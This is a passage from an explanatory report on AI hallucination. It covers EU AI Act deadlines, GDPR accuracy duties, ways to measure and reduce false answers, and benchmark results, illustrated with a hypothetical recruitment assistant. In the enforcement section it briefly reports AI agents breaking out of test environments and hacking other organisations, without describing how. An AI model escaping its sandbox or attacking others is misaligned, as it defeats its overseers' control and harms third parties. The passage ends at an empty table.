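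The right to an explanation has a less certain start date. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, a guide to the amended text, notes that people may obtain explanations of individual decisions based on listed high-risk systems. The EU postponed the rules that classify a system as high-risk, so a rejected applicant probably can't use this right before December 2027, even though the EU did not explicitly postpone the article that grants it.

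### Whether the delay was right

The European Union gives three practical reasons for the delay: the technical standards that would show providers how to comply were late, member states were slow to set up supervisory authorities, and complying cost more than expected. These are fair points about a requirement like "appropriate accuracy". Without a standard, an employer could spend a year measuring how well its system agrees with recruiters and then learn that the official method measures something else. The law firm Cooley also describes legal uncertainty about how companies could have shown that they complied.

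The argument for delay is much weaker for other duties that the EU postponed at the same time. An employer doesn't need a technical standard to tell applicants that software scored them, or to train the recruiter who reviews the scores. A narrower delay could have kept these duties on schedule and still addressed most of the complaint.

The delay also makes existing equality law harder to enforce. Under the amended Act, a national equality body can obtain an employer's AI documentation through the market surveillance authority, the national office that supervises AI systems. But the high-risk rules don't require the employer to write most of that documentation until December 2027. Until then, a job applicant who suspects discrimination still has rights under equality law but has less evidence to prove her case.

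There is also a risk of another delay, because the new dates are fixed whether or not the standards are ready. If the standards are late again, companies that did nothing will have a good case for another postponement, and those that prepared early will have spent money for no advantage. The exception for older systems makes this worse by rewarding companies that launch just before the deadline. But applying the rules on the original dates, before anyone knew how to follow them, might have produced a lot of paperwork and little protection. On balance, the EU had good grounds to postpone the technical requirements, but not the simple duties to inform people.

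### Fines and enforcement so far

Eduverse sets out the AI Act's maximum fines, which depend on the breach. The maximum is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for a banned practice, €15 million or 3% for a breach of most other duties, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving misleading information to an authority. The higher of the two figures applies to large companies and the lower to small ones. The amending regulation extends the lower maximum to somewhat larger "small mid-cap" companies, except for banned practices. If the invented employer has a turnover of €100 million, the maximum fine for failing to disclose that "Anna" is a machine is €3 million for a small or small mid-cap company and €15 million for a larger one.

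National authorities will supervise this employer. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models, as well as systems whose maker, or a company in the same group, also built the underlying model. For these systems, it can inspect premises and impose daily penalties until the company complies.

So far, the Commission's only known enforcement has been to request information. It first used its new powers in August 2026, when it demanded information from leading developers on cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. In September a Commission spokesman said it could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October the Commission sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents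 had broken out of test environments and hacked other organisations.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing a Bloomberg story, reports that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic may open in December 2026 or January 2027. On 6 December the Commission still said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. It had not fined either company. A fine may also be hard to defend, because the Act exempts research and the break-outs happened during testing. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) also raises doubt about whether the Act covers models that escape a test.

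An employer can learn little about its own risk from these cases. They concern hacking, security and copyright, and no authority can enforce "appropriate accuracy" against a recruitment system before December 2027.

### Laws that already apply

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, has applied since 2018 and covers some hallucinations. Its Article 5 requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase errors without delay. If a summary states that an applicant's last employer dismissed her when she in fact resigned, that is false personal data, and she can demand a correction and complain to the data protection authority. The invented childcare benefit is not personal data, so the GDPR does not cover it. A breach of the accuracy principle can lead to a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide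 turnover, which is more than the AI Act's ceiling for an inaccurate high-risk system.

Correcting the summary is easy because the employer can delete a sentence from a file. Correcting a public chatbot that falsely states that a real person committed a crime is much harder, because the model generates the claim afresh each time and there may be no stored sentence to correct. The developer can block answers about that person, but whatever produced the claim remains in the model. A complainant can argue that the law requires an actual correction, while the developer can reply that it requires reasonable steps and that blocking is one. A general warning that the chatbot makes mistakes is a weaker defence, because the accuracy principle has no exception for data that comes with a warning.

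Article 22 of the GDPR also gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must still let the person obtain human review, state their view and contest the decision.

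Human involvement therefore matters under the GDPR, although it does not affect a system's class under the AI Act. However, the person must have a real influence on the decision. In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. By the same reasoning, an employer whose recruiters almost always follow the assistant's score could be making automated decisions, even though a person confirms each one.

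The EU may change these rules. It is still negotiating amendments to the GDPR that the Commission proposed together with the changes to the AI Act, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Freshfields expects agreement in the first half of 2027.

EU equality law forbids discrimination in recruitment on grounds that include sex, ethnic origin, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation. It also forbids indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral practice puts a group at a particular disadvantage without an objective justification. An employer can break this rule without intending to or knowing it. If the assistant gives lower scores for career breaks, and most applicants with career breaks are women, the employer must be able to justify that criterion, and the fact that the model applied it is not a justification.

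Consumer law matters less here, because applicants are usually not acting as consumers. But if a shop's chatbot invents a right to return goods and a customer buys because of it, the shop may have unlawfully misled a consumer. The AI Act sets no accuracy requirement for many ordinary chatbots, so consumer law does more than the Act to limit their false statements.

### The United States and China

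The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act. Colorado came closest with a broad 2024 law on high-risk AI, but replaced it with a narrower one on 14 May 2026, before it had taken effect. The new law applies to automated tools that materially influence important decisions about people, and takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). It covers job applicants, according to the law firm Proskauer.

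Colorado has removed some of its AI duties, whereas the EU has only postponed its own. The state dropped the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and the requirement for annual impact assessments, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). Disclosure and record-keeping duties remain. Only the state's attorney general can enforce them, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. If each applicant counted as a separate violation, the maximum penalty for 750 applicants would be $15 million. General discrimination law still applies, so a biased score can be unlawful in Colorado even though the employer has no specific duty to prevent it.

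China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require companies that offer such services to the public to take effective steps to prevent discrimination and make their output more accurate and reliable, but they set no error rate. Because the measures cover only services for the public, they would apply to the chat window on a Chinese careers page but not to scores that only recruiters see, although Chinese data protection law covers those scores. By contrast, the accuracy requirement in the EU's AI Act applies to the scores but not to the chat window.

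## Measuring how often a system states falsehoods

None of these laws sets an error rate for the employer to meet, but the employer can work one out from its own accounts. With the invented figures used earlier, the chat window makes money when 3% of its answers are wrong and loses money when more than 4.8% are. The employer therefore needs a test precise enough to distinguish 3% from 4.8%.

### Building the test

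The questions should come from real use. Before the launch, the employer can take a random sample of emails in which earlier applicants asked about jobs, pay and benefits, with personal details removed. Questions that developers make up are usually too easy, because they know what the handbook covers and use its vocabulary. A real applicant may ask about childcare, parking and a visa in one misspelled sentence. The developers shouldn't see the sample while they write the system prompt. Otherwise they will fix the answers to those questions, and the test will understate how often applicants get wrong answers.

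Some of the questions must have no answer. The handbook may not cover the subject, the company may not have decided yet (next year's pay rise, for example), or the question may assume something false, as in "How do I claim the childcare allowance?" when the company offers none. The assistant should then abstain (say it does not know) or point out the false assumption. Better models will still need to do this, because some real questions will remain unanswerable, such as the birthday of someone who has not had it listed anywhere, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

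Graders then split each answer into single claims and check each one against a source the employer has chosen in advance. For example, if the assistant writes that staff get 30 days of leave, can work from home twice a week and receive half of their childcare costs, graders check three claims against the company's current benefits list. They should separately record whether each claim matches the passages that the search program fetched, because a wrong claim that matches them points to a fault in the documents or the search.

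Each claim is right, wrong or unsupported. The assistant may also abstain and make no claim. For the reasons given earlier, this employer counts unsupported claims as wrong.

In the example, one of the three claims is wrong, and it leaves the applicant with a false belief about childcare. If the assistant added seven true remarks about the company's history, only one claim in ten would be wrong, but the applicant would still have that false belief. The employer should therefore report the share of answers that contain at least one wrong claim, which the net value formula also uses. Counting individual wrong claims is more useful for finding which subjects cause errors.

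The same procedure works for the summaries, with the application as the source. Graders should also note what each summary omits, because a summary can be entirely true and still leave out the nursing licence.

### Which system is better

Suppose the employer gives 100 difficult questions to two systems. System A answers 60 correctly, gets 24 wrong and abstains on 16. System B answers 45 correctly, gets 5 wrong and abstains on 50.

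| Measure | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (right answers among all questions) | 60% | 45% |
| Wrong answers among all questions | 24% | 5% |
| Wrong answers among attempts | 29% | 10% |
| Wrong answers among questions not answered correctly | 60% | 9% |
| Score with no penalty for errors | 60 | 45 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 per error | 36 | 40 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 per error | −12 | 30 |

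A's supplier could truthfully advertise its higher accuracy, and B's supplier its lower hallucination rate, 9% against A's 60%. The employer cannot choose by error rate alone, because a system that abstains on every question makes no errors. The employer needs the number of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, from which it can work out every row of the table.

The last three rows combine these counts into one number. Each right answer adds 1 point, each abstention adds 0 and each error subtracts $L$ points. A's score is $60 - 24L$ and B's is $45 - 5L$, so A scores higher only if $L$ is below 15/19, or about 0.79. A is therefore the better choice only if the harm from a false answer is less than about four fifths of the benefit from a right one.

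The penalty also determines when a system should guess. If it has a probability $p$ of being right, answering earns $p - L(1-p)$ on average, and abstaining earns 0. Answering is better when $p - L(1-p) > 0$, which rearranges to

$$p > t = \frac{L}{1+L}$$

With no penalty, the threshold $t$ is 0, so even a wild guess is worth making. A penalty of 1 raises it to 50%, a penalty of 3 to 75%, and a penalty of 9 to 90%.

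For the chat window, a right answer is worth €2 and a wrong one costs €40, so $L$ is 20 and the threshold is about 95%. At that penalty A scores −420 and B scores −55. On questions this hard, the employer would do better to use neither and send every applicant to a recruiter.

Kalai and colleagues found the same reversal when they ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, while GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly and abstained on the rest. Ranking them by accuracy would favor o4-mini, even though it made almost four times as many errors.

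Measuring accuracy alone can also make a useful fix look harmful. When the same researchers made Gemini 3 Pro abstain whenever two of its drafts disagreed, its accuracy fell from 71% to 61%. But with one point deducted per error, its score rose from 43 to 52 points per 100 questions. This matters because developers choose models and training methods partly by benchmark scores. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential benchmarks and found only one that gives any credit for admitting uncertainty, and that credit is minimal.

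### Telling the model how it will be scored

A test is slightly unfair if it penalizes wrong answers without telling the model, because the prompt doesn't indicate whether to give a best guess or be cautious. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring in the question itself. For example, a note at the end could offer full credit for a right answer, 75% for abstaining and nothing for a wrong answer. Guessing then raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right, which is the same threshold as with a penalty of 3.

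Telling a model how its answers will be scored shows whether it abstains out of caution or ignorance. When the note said that only correct answers would earn credit, GPT-5-mini abstained on 1.5% of the questions and got 21.8% right, slightly more than o4-mini's 20.2%. So o4-mini's earlier lead in accuracy came from guessing more often.

The method also exposes overconfidence. Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 in February 2026. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero even though the questions included the scoring rules, so a program that always abstained would have scored higher. Newer models have replaced these four, but the test is easy to repeat.

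Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a test with stated scoring differs from ordinary use. This objection is weaker for the employer, which writes the system prompt and can put the scoring there. The employer should then run the test with that exact prompt, since a model may guess despite the instruction.

Calibration is the agreement between how confident a system is and how often it is right. It does not replace any of these measures, because it does not show how many answers are false. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system that answers every question wrongly and reports 0% confidence each time is perfectly calibrated. Calibration would still help the employer decide which answers a recruiter should check.

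### Using a model as the grader

A recruiter who spends two minutes on each answer needs more than 33 hours to grade 1,000. A model judge (a language model that grades another system's outputs) can grade them in minutes, but it makes mistakes that the employer has to correct for.

Suppose a judge marks 8% of the answers as wrong. The recruiters grade some of the same answers by hand and find that the judge flags 80% of the wrong answers (its sensitivity, $s = 0.80$) and passes 95% of the right ones (its specificity, $c = 0.95$). If the true error rate is $e$, the share that the judge flags is

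$$f = s\,e + (1-c)(1-e)$$

Solving for $e$ gives

$$e = \frac{f + c - 1}{s + c - 1} = \frac{0.08 + 0.95 - 1}{0.80 + 0.95 - 1} = \frac{0.03}{0.75} = 0.04$$

So the true error rate is 4%, half of the 8% that the judge flagged. In 1,000 answers, 40 are wrong, and the judge flags 32 of them. It also flags 48 of the 960 right answers. More than half of its flags are false alarms, even though it passes 95% of right answers, because right answers far outnumber wrong ones.

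An accurate correction requires an accurate estimate of specificity. At a specificity of 0.93, the same 8% would imply a true error rate of 1.4%, and at 0.97 it would imply 6.5%. The chat window is comfortably profitable at 1.4% and loses money at 6.5%. A hand-graded sample of 200 right answers is too small to distinguish between these cases, because it estimates specificity with a margin of error of about three percentage points.

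It is often simpler to have the judge sort the answers and people count the errors. Recruiters could recheck all 80 flagged answers and a random 300 of the other 920. They would find 32 errors among the flagged answers and perhaps 3 among the 300. At that rate, the whole unflagged group would contain about 9 errors, for an estimated total of 41, or 4.1%, with a plausible range of roughly 3.4% to 5.9%. This method takes 380 human checks instead of 1,000 and doesn't require knowing the judge's sensitivity or specificity.

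The judge's instructions also affect scores. WildBench, the only one of the ten benchmarks that gives any credit for uncertainty, has its judges score answers out of 10. An answer that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, while a fair answer with some hallucinations gets 5 or 6. Kalai and colleagues observe that "I don't know" may therefore score lower than a partly invented answer. Judges also sometimes accept long answers that are wrong.

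A judge may also favour models related to itself. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester of AI models, uses judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in one of its tests to reduce this bias, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. An employer whose assistant runs on one company's model could sensibly use a judge from another company.

Older automatic methods grade an answer by comparing it with a list of accepted ones. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, warn that such matching can reject a valid answer whose wording isn't on the list. An error rate from matching alone may therefore be too high, so they had people review some of the grades.

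### How many answers to check

If a system's true error rate were 1%, the chance of finding no errors in 300 random answers would be $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. Finding none therefore rules out rates above 1% with roughly 95% confidence, but it doesn't show whether the rate is 0.5% or zero. In general, finding no errors in $n$ random answers rules out rates above about $3/n$ with the same confidence.

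If the recruiters instead find 9 errors in 300 answers, their best estimate is 3%, but the true rate could plausibly be between about 1.6% and 5.6%. That range includes the 4.8% break-even point, so the employer still wouldn't know whether the chat window makes or loses money. With 30 errors in 1,000 answers, the range narrows to about 2.1% to 4.3%, which is entirely below the break-even point, so the employer can conclude that the chat window makes money.

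These figures assume that the answers are independent. Ten answers from the same conversation, or ten claims from the same answer, provide less information than ten answers from different applicants, because one misunderstanding can make them all wrong. The employer also needs a sample this large for each group whose error rate it wants to measure separately, such as Polish speakers.

Random sampling is impractical for the rarest losses. In the earlier example, one wrong answer in 10,000 led to a loss of €200,000. If 3% of answers are wrong, that is one answer in about 333,000, and the employer would have to grade a million to be 95% sure of seeing one. It is better to write questions where a wrong answer could lead to such a loss, for instance about visas or pension rights, and check whether the assistant gets them wrong. This can reveal a dangerous weakness, but not how often it appears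 in use.

The employer can also sample more of the risky questions and correct for it afterwards. In the earlier example, a program flagged a fifth of the answers, and 9% of those were wrong, compared with 1.5% of the rest. If graders took half of their sample from each group, they would find errors in about 5.3% of it. Weighting the groups by their real sizes gives $0.2 \times 9\% + 0.8 \times 1.5\% = 3\%$. Without the weighting, the employer would overestimate the error rate and might cancel a profitable service.

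### What a hallucination rate of 59% means

*AA-Omniscience* is a public benchmark on which leading models have very different hallucination rates. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) designed it to measure abstention as well as knowledge, because most benchmarks reward guessing. The current version has 3,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health, business and software engineering. Models must answer from memory, without tools, and a judge model grades each answer as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted.

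Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put the rate at 59% in late 2026 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Effort is a setting for how much a model reasons before it answers. The firm's October post on Gemini 4 Carbon gave 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for its Gemini 4 Argon. Artificial Analysis' current leaderboard, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, also lists Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort, at 4%. The model's rate is therefore nearly three times as high at high effort as at medium effort, and a developer can change this setting in a line of code.

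Artificial Analysis calculates the rate by dividing a model's incorrect answers by all its responses that weren't correct, including partial answers and abstentions. A rate of 59% therefore doesn't mean that 59% of the model's answers are false. System A scored 60% on this measure and system B scored 9%. When GPT-6.2 Astra fails to give the right answer, it usually gives a wrong one, while Gemini 4 Argon almost never does.

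A model can have the highest accuracy and net score on the leaderboard and still be wrong more often than not when it lacks the right answer. At maximum effort, Claude Fable 5.2 leads on both measures. It answers 79% of the questions correctly, and its net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, is 67. About 12% of its answers must therefore be incorrect. These make up about 57% of the 21% of responses that were not correct, and that share is its hallucination rate.

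A model's hallucination rate can even rise when the model improves. Suppose system A learns the answers to 12 of the 16 questions on which it abstained. It now has 72 right answers, still 24 wrong ones and 4 abstentions, so its hallucination rate rises from 60% to 86%. A low rate can also simply mean that a model abstains a lot, which is sensible for a small model but doesn't mean it knows much. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the leaderboard, at 8%.

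Rates from different tests are not comparable. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported a hallucination rate of 4.2%, while Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 51% for the same model that month. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, found that OpenAI's figure changed from 4.2% to 2% and back within about a day. OpenAI told her that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points and that it had made corrections. Two researchers at Stanford told her that OpenAI's technical documentation did not give the number of test questions. Without that number, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether a change from 4.2% to 2% is due to more than chance.

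Artificial Analysis changed the benchmark between GPT-6 Astra's score of 51% and GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 59%, removing questions that had become too easy. It warns against comparing scores across the two versions of the benchmark, so the increase does not show that OpenAI's models got worse.

### Tests closer to office work

The recruitment assistant works from documents, so a test of memory covers only part of what can go wrong. GDP.pdf, created by the company Surge AI, asks questions about 100 long professional documents totalling 4,592 pages. Experts wrote 1,275 criteria for the answers, and a model gets credit for a task only if it meets every criterion for that task. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 33.2%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol at 28.2% and Claude Fable 5.1 at 26.2%.

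An answer also fails if it leaves something out, so this result doesn't mean that two thirds of the answers contained falsehoods. Each task has about 13 criteria, and a model with an independent 92% chance of meeting each one would meet them all on only about a third of the tasks. The test can also miss falsehoods. The judge is given the question, the answer and one criterion at a time, but not the document, so it doesn't catch an invented detail that no criterion covers.

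In Harvey LAB-AA, a test based on 120 private legal tasks, graders check everything the model writes against the source documents, and the model gets no credit for a task if its answer contains a single material hallucination. MLCR-AA, a test on long medical records, similarly requires an answer to be complete and to contradict nothing in the record. An employer could apply the same rule to summaries of job applications, where one invented qualification can decide who gets an interview.

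The closest public test for the scoring function is AA-Paperclip, part of Artificial Analysis' *Decision Index v2.1*. Models extract facts from 1,500 résumés, receipts, invoices and research papers, and make decisions about each. The index also measures whether a decision stays the same when the tester rewords or reorders the options. This check is worth copying because an applicant's score shouldn't depend on the order of the criteria in the system prompt.

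### From public benchmarks to one application

There is some reason to trust public results, even though models may have seen the published questions during training. Artificial Analysis compared 86 models on published and unpublished questions, and their net scores were almost the same, with a correlation of 0.991, so the results hold for new questions of the same type.

Results on one type of question don't necessarily hold for another. Terven and colleagues trained a program to decide whether to show or withhold each answer from Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, and compared it with a simpler filter based on the model's own confidence. On new questions from TriviaQA, the set used for training, the program raised the share of questions answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the share of those answers that were wrong from 23.0% to 14.5%. On NQ-Open, another set of short factual questions, it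 still beat the filter but scored worse than withholding every answer would have. A larger model might adapt better, but since these results didn't carry over between two sets of trivia questions, the employer has little reason to expect them to carry over to questions about its staff handbook.

It is also hard to guess whether the assistant will do better or worse than the AA-Omniscience results suggest. It might do better because it can look things up. In Google's factuality benchmark, models did much better with search than from memory, according to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*. Applicants' questions are also easier than questions chosen because models often fail them. But the assistant might do worse because of faults in the rest of the application, which a test of the model leaves out.

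Public rates are most useful for drawing up a shortlist. A model that usually guesses rather than declining to answer on AA-Omniscience may well also guess when the handbook doesn't contain the answer, so its test needs more unanswerable questions. The employer can then run two or three candidates on the same 1,000 questions inside the complete application, with its real prompt, documents and checks.

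Even then, a small difference may be chance. Suppose one model gets 40 questions wrong and another gets 30 wrong, and 20 of those questions are the same. The models then differ on 30 questions, of which the first model gets 20 wrong and the second gets 10 wrong. A fair coin tossed 30 times gives a split at least that uneven about one time in ten. The employer might reasonably choose the second model anyway if the prices are equal, but it should test both models on more questions before paying much extra for it.

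At the recruiters' rate of €36 an hour, grading 1,000 answers by hand costs €1,200 per model. Cutting the error rate by one percentage point is worth up to €4,200 a month to this employer, so the test quickly pays for itself if it leads the employer to choose a better model.

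## Reducing false statements

A test measures how often the employer's assistant is wrong. To reduce the errors, the employer also has to know what causes them, because a remedy for one cause may not work for another. Some errors come from how developers train language models, and others from the employer's documents and search program.

### Why models state falsehoods

Developers first train a language model to predict the text in a huge collection, a stage called pretraining. In a 2026 Nature article, Kalai and colleagues proved that pretraining produces errors even if every statement in the collection is true.

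Their proof compares writing true statements with recognising them. Imagine a quiz in which half the statements are true ones like those in the training data and half are random plausible falsehoods. A model can take this quiz without extra training. If it gives a statement a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible false statements, that counts as the verdict "valid". Anything lower counts as "false". The share of falsehoods in the model's own writing then obeys

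$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{quiz}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $\text{err}_{\text{quiz}}$ is the share of the quiz that the model misjudges and $|V|$ is the number of valid statements. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the threshold and their total probability in the training data.

The factor of 2 arises because the falsehoods share half of the quiz, so each one counts for $1/(2|E|)$. The model misjudges a falsehood only if it would write it with a probability above $1/|E|$, which is twice as much. The model can also make the opposite mistake and give true statements too little probability. In a well-calibrated model, nearly all of the leftover probability goes to falsehoods.

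For a fact like a birthday, both corrections are small because there are 364 wrong dates for each right one and pretraining tends to keep $\delta$ low. If the training data never mention a person's birthday, the model can only guess on the quiz and gets about half of it wrong, so the bound on false statements is close to 100%.

The share of facts that appear only once in the training data can be used to estimate how many are missing from it. This follows from Alan Turing's estimate that the chance of the next item being new is roughly the share of the sample made up of items seen exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. Models rarely get a country's capital wrong because every capital appears many times.

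Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested this on simple word-pair models trained on facts about films. As the share of facts appearing once in the training data rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false outputs rose from about 0 to about 50%. They also tested the effect of $\delta$ by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples, which made the models overconfident about those examples. The repetition reduced hallucination by up to 40%, with significant reductions in six of eight configurations. An employer that rents a model can't use this method, but the results are good evidence that the theorem describes a real effect.

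After pretraining, developers train the model further, partly to remove such errors. Tests scored by accuracy work against this, because they give "I don't know" no more credit than a wrong guess. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice on such a test, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. Developers who pick models by accuracy will tend to pick ones that guess.

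The theorem assumes error-free training data and a finite set of plausible statements. The result about facts seen once also assumes that the facts follow no pattern. Relaxing these assumptions would mostly make the errors worse. The theorem also assumes calibration, but a model can escape the bound by giving that up. For example, a model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, an earlier version of the article). Further training can move a model partway towards this, and a search program can supply a fact that the model never learned. So the 20% is not a forecast for any finished product, and the theorem sets no minimum error rate for the recruitment assistant.

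### Finding the cause in one application

Suppose the employer's test found 30 wrong answers in 1,000. For each one, a recruiter looks for the right answer in the company's documents, and then in the passages the search program fetched. If the documents contain the answer but the fetched passages don't, she pastes in the right passage and asks again. If the answer is now right, the search caused the error. At ten minutes per error, checking all 30 costs €180.

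| Cause | What the recruiter sees | First repair |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | No document contains the answer | Write it down, or make the assistant abstain |
| Not found | The documents contain it, but the fetched passages don't | Improve the search |
| Outdated | The passages contain an old answer | Replace the document and delete the old one |
| Misread | The passages contain the right answer, but the assistant gives another | Change the prompt or model, or check each claim |
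| Confused | The passages concern another person or firm | Search by applicant or company number, not by name |

A language model can help by labeling whether the fetched documents are enough to infer the answer, as in *Sufficient Context* (2024). Checking only that the search returned something isn't enough. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (Do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) tested three commercial products that answer questions from a customer's documents. In the two products that reveal whether an answer came with sources, 98% and 100% of the wrong answers did. In pilot runs of one product, a third of the failures occurred even though the fetched text contained the right answer. *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG* (2026) likewise finds that good retrieval often goes together with unfaithful answers, so a better search program may not help much.

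A passage that partly answers a question is riskier than one that doesn't address it. *CLADE* (2026) gave three small models pages that did not contain the answer. When a page had nothing on the point, the models abstained 28.5 percentage points more often than with no page. When it included the answer's general category, the increase was only 14.7 points, and the models guessed instead. If a handbook includes "we support working parents" but no details, a model could easily invent a childcare payment.

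Models also have trouble noticing when one person has been confused with another. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) replaced names in passages with others of the same type, so that the text still read naturally. In its tests, telling small models to abstain did not solve the problem. If two applicants are both called Anna Nowak, the search program should give the model only one of their files.

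Outdated facts can come from the documents or from the model's memory. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) advises against letting the model's memory correct documents that are newer and more authoritative. The employer should follow this advice for its handbook, as long as someone keeps the handbook up to date.

### Retrieval with citations

Retrieval addresses facts that the model never learned. With citations, the model also names the passage behind each statement.

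Retrieval can greatly reduce false answers. In one test, do Rosario and colleagues asked 1,000 short factual questions three times each. A model without documents answered about 56% of them wrongly, while the three products with retrieval answered 2–3% wrongly. The conditions favoured retrieval, because the researchers had collected one document for every question, and 982 of those documents contained the answer.

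The other 18 questions are more informative for the employer, since none of the documents answered them. CustomGPT.ai's product answered 17% of the time, OpenAI's 22% and Google's 98%, although its prompt told it to decline. Google's product got most of these answers right by drawing on its training data. That data wouldn't include an unpublished staff benefit, so the product would probably make up answers about one, although the researchers didn't test private documents. The researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, but they published their records, and their own product scored lowest of the three on the main measure. Google's product also ran on one of the company's cheaper models, so the result may not hold for Google's best models.

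Retrieval cost between $0.0018 and $0.10 per question, or $18 to $1,000 for 10,000 answers a month. With retrieval, the typical wait rose from 3 seconds to between 7 and 12. Results get worse with harder material. *SoK* (2026), a review of retrieval systems, cites a study in which legal research tools with retrieval hallucinated at rates of up to 33%.

Citations let readers check an answer, but they don't guarantee that it is correct. In *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), 14 models wrote research reports with links. For the leading commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and over 80% led to a relevant page, but the pages supported only 39–77% of the claims. Raising the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150 reduced the share of supported claims from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

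These figures probably overstate how many statements are false. The researchers counted a link at the end of a passage as the source for every uncited sentence before it, and *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that many claims are supported by a different source from the one attached. Invented links are rarer, and *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) puts them at 4.8% for models with search and 10.7% for agents that carry out long research tasks.

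The employer's task is easier because it has one handbook to check answers against instead of the whole web. The employer can require the assistant to quote the sentence it relies on, then use an ordinary program to check that the sentence appears word for word in the handbook. This check costs almost nothing to run and catches invented quotations, but it misses real quotations that don't support the answer.

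### Abstention by threshold or training

The simplest way to make a model abstain is to tell it to say "I don't know" when unsure. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li et al., 2026) tested this on factual questions about obscure subjects, without giving the models documents to consult. The share of questions that GPT-5 mini answered fell from 97% to 29%, and a small Llama model stopped answering almost entirely. Of the answers GPT-5 mini still gave, 22% were wrong, down from 53%, but it also withheld more than half of the answers it would have got right.

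A fuller prompt gave a better balance between avoiding wrong answers and keeping right ones. It asked for a confidence score, stated the points for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and added principles such as making no assumptions without evidence. With this prompt, GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the questions and kept 81% of its right answers, but 36% of the answers it gave were wrong. Showing only the 56% of answers with the highest stated confidence worked slightly better for this model, with 32% wrong, but the fuller prompt worked better for the other two models.

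Before using a threshold, the employer has to grade several hundred answers to check how well calibrated the confidence scores are. If answers with a stated confidence of 98% are right only 90% of the time, the chat window should withhold them, because its hypothetical costs require answers to be right about 95% of the time. The employer has to repeat the check when it changes the model or the kind of question. The filters that Terven and colleagues built on one set of trivia questions did not work well enough on another.

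Terven and colleagues also tried training the model itself to abstain, by rewarding right answers and penalising wrong ones. This brought no consistent gain, but training a separate program to select answers did. Each training run used only 504 questions, so a large developer might well do better with more. A separate selector is the safer purchase for an employer because it leaves the answering model unchanged.

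Any of these methods can make the assistant decline to answer so often that people stop using it, or decline more often for some groups of applicants than for others.

### Agreement between repeated answers

A model that is guessing will often give different answers when asked the same question twice. Kalai and colleagues tested a remedy based on this with four models and the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. Each model answered every question twice, independently, and then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they were, the researchers kept the first answer. If not, they replaced it with "I don't know".

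The table shows each score without the check and then with it. A right answer scores 1 point and an abstention scores 0. An error scores 0 in the accuracy columns and −1 in the others.

| Model | Accuracy | Score with penalty | Accuracy, rule stated | Score with penalty, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
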